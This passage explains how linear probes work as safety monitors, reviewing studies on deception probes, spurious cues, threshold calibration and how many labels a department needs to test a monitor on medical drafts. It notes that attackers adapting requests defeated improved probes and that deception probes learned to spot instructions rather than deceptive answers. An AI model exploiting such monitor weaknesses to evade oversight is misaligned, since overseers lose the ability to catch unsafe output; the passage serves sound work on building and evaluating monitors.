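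Probes that score a request by its highest-scoring tokens, or by the highest average score over a short stretch of text, did better on long requests. Kramár and colleagues still needed varied training data to make the probes work well across different kinds of request. Their improvements did little against attackers who kept adapting their requests to get past the monitor.

A probe can also learn a different distinction from the one its trainers intended. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) trained probes to detect deception using pairs of conversations with identical answers, where only the preceding instructions made an answer honest or deceptive. The probes were almost perfect on similar pairs, and most scored above 0.95 on another dataset built in the same way. On a role-playing dataset, in which the answers themselves were deceptive,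 the best probe reached only 0.706. The probes had apparently learned to recognise instructions to deceive, which is less useful for finding deceptive answers. Model size may also matter, since an earlier probe on Llama-3.3-70B scored 0.964 on the role-playing data.

A single word can have a similar effect. McKenzie and colleagues' probe classified a message about collecting a food delivery through emergency exit doors as high-stakes, but not after they removed the word "emergency". If most of the department's few unsafe examples mention chest pain, its probe might likewise learn to classify any draft that mentions it as unsafe.

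One remedy is to give the probe fewer parameters to learn. In *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, Mahadik and Skapars (2026) found a few directions in a model's activations that separate harmful personas from harmless ones, without using labelled examples of the task. They then trained probes on each text's position along those directions instead of on all its activations. Over ten datasets, these probes generalised better than ordinary ones. With ten directions, a probe would learn 11 parameters from the consultant's labels instead of 8,193. This can only work if the directions capture what makes a draft unsafe, and a medical error may have little to do with a harmful persona.

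Replacing the strong model is less of a problem if the new model was derived from the old one. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) trained probes for harmful requests on base models from four families and applied them to later versions, including chat and reasoning models. The AUC stayed about the same, although the direction that separates harmful from harmless requests had rotated by up to 35 degrees.

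A monitor raises an alarm when a score exceeds a threshold, and the threshold chosen on one dataset didn't work well on another. On a separate set of prompts, the probes flagged 29% to 42% of harmless requests that sounded harmful. A probe can thus keep ranking examples fairly well but raise too many false alarms to be useful, so the department should set aside some trusted labels to choose the threshold on its own drafts.

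A hundred labels are too few to do this precisely. If 95 of the consultant's drafts are safe and a monitor raises no alarm on any of them, its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 3%. Its miss rate is even less certain, because only five drafts are unsafe. A monitor that catches all five could still miss almost half of later unsafe drafts.
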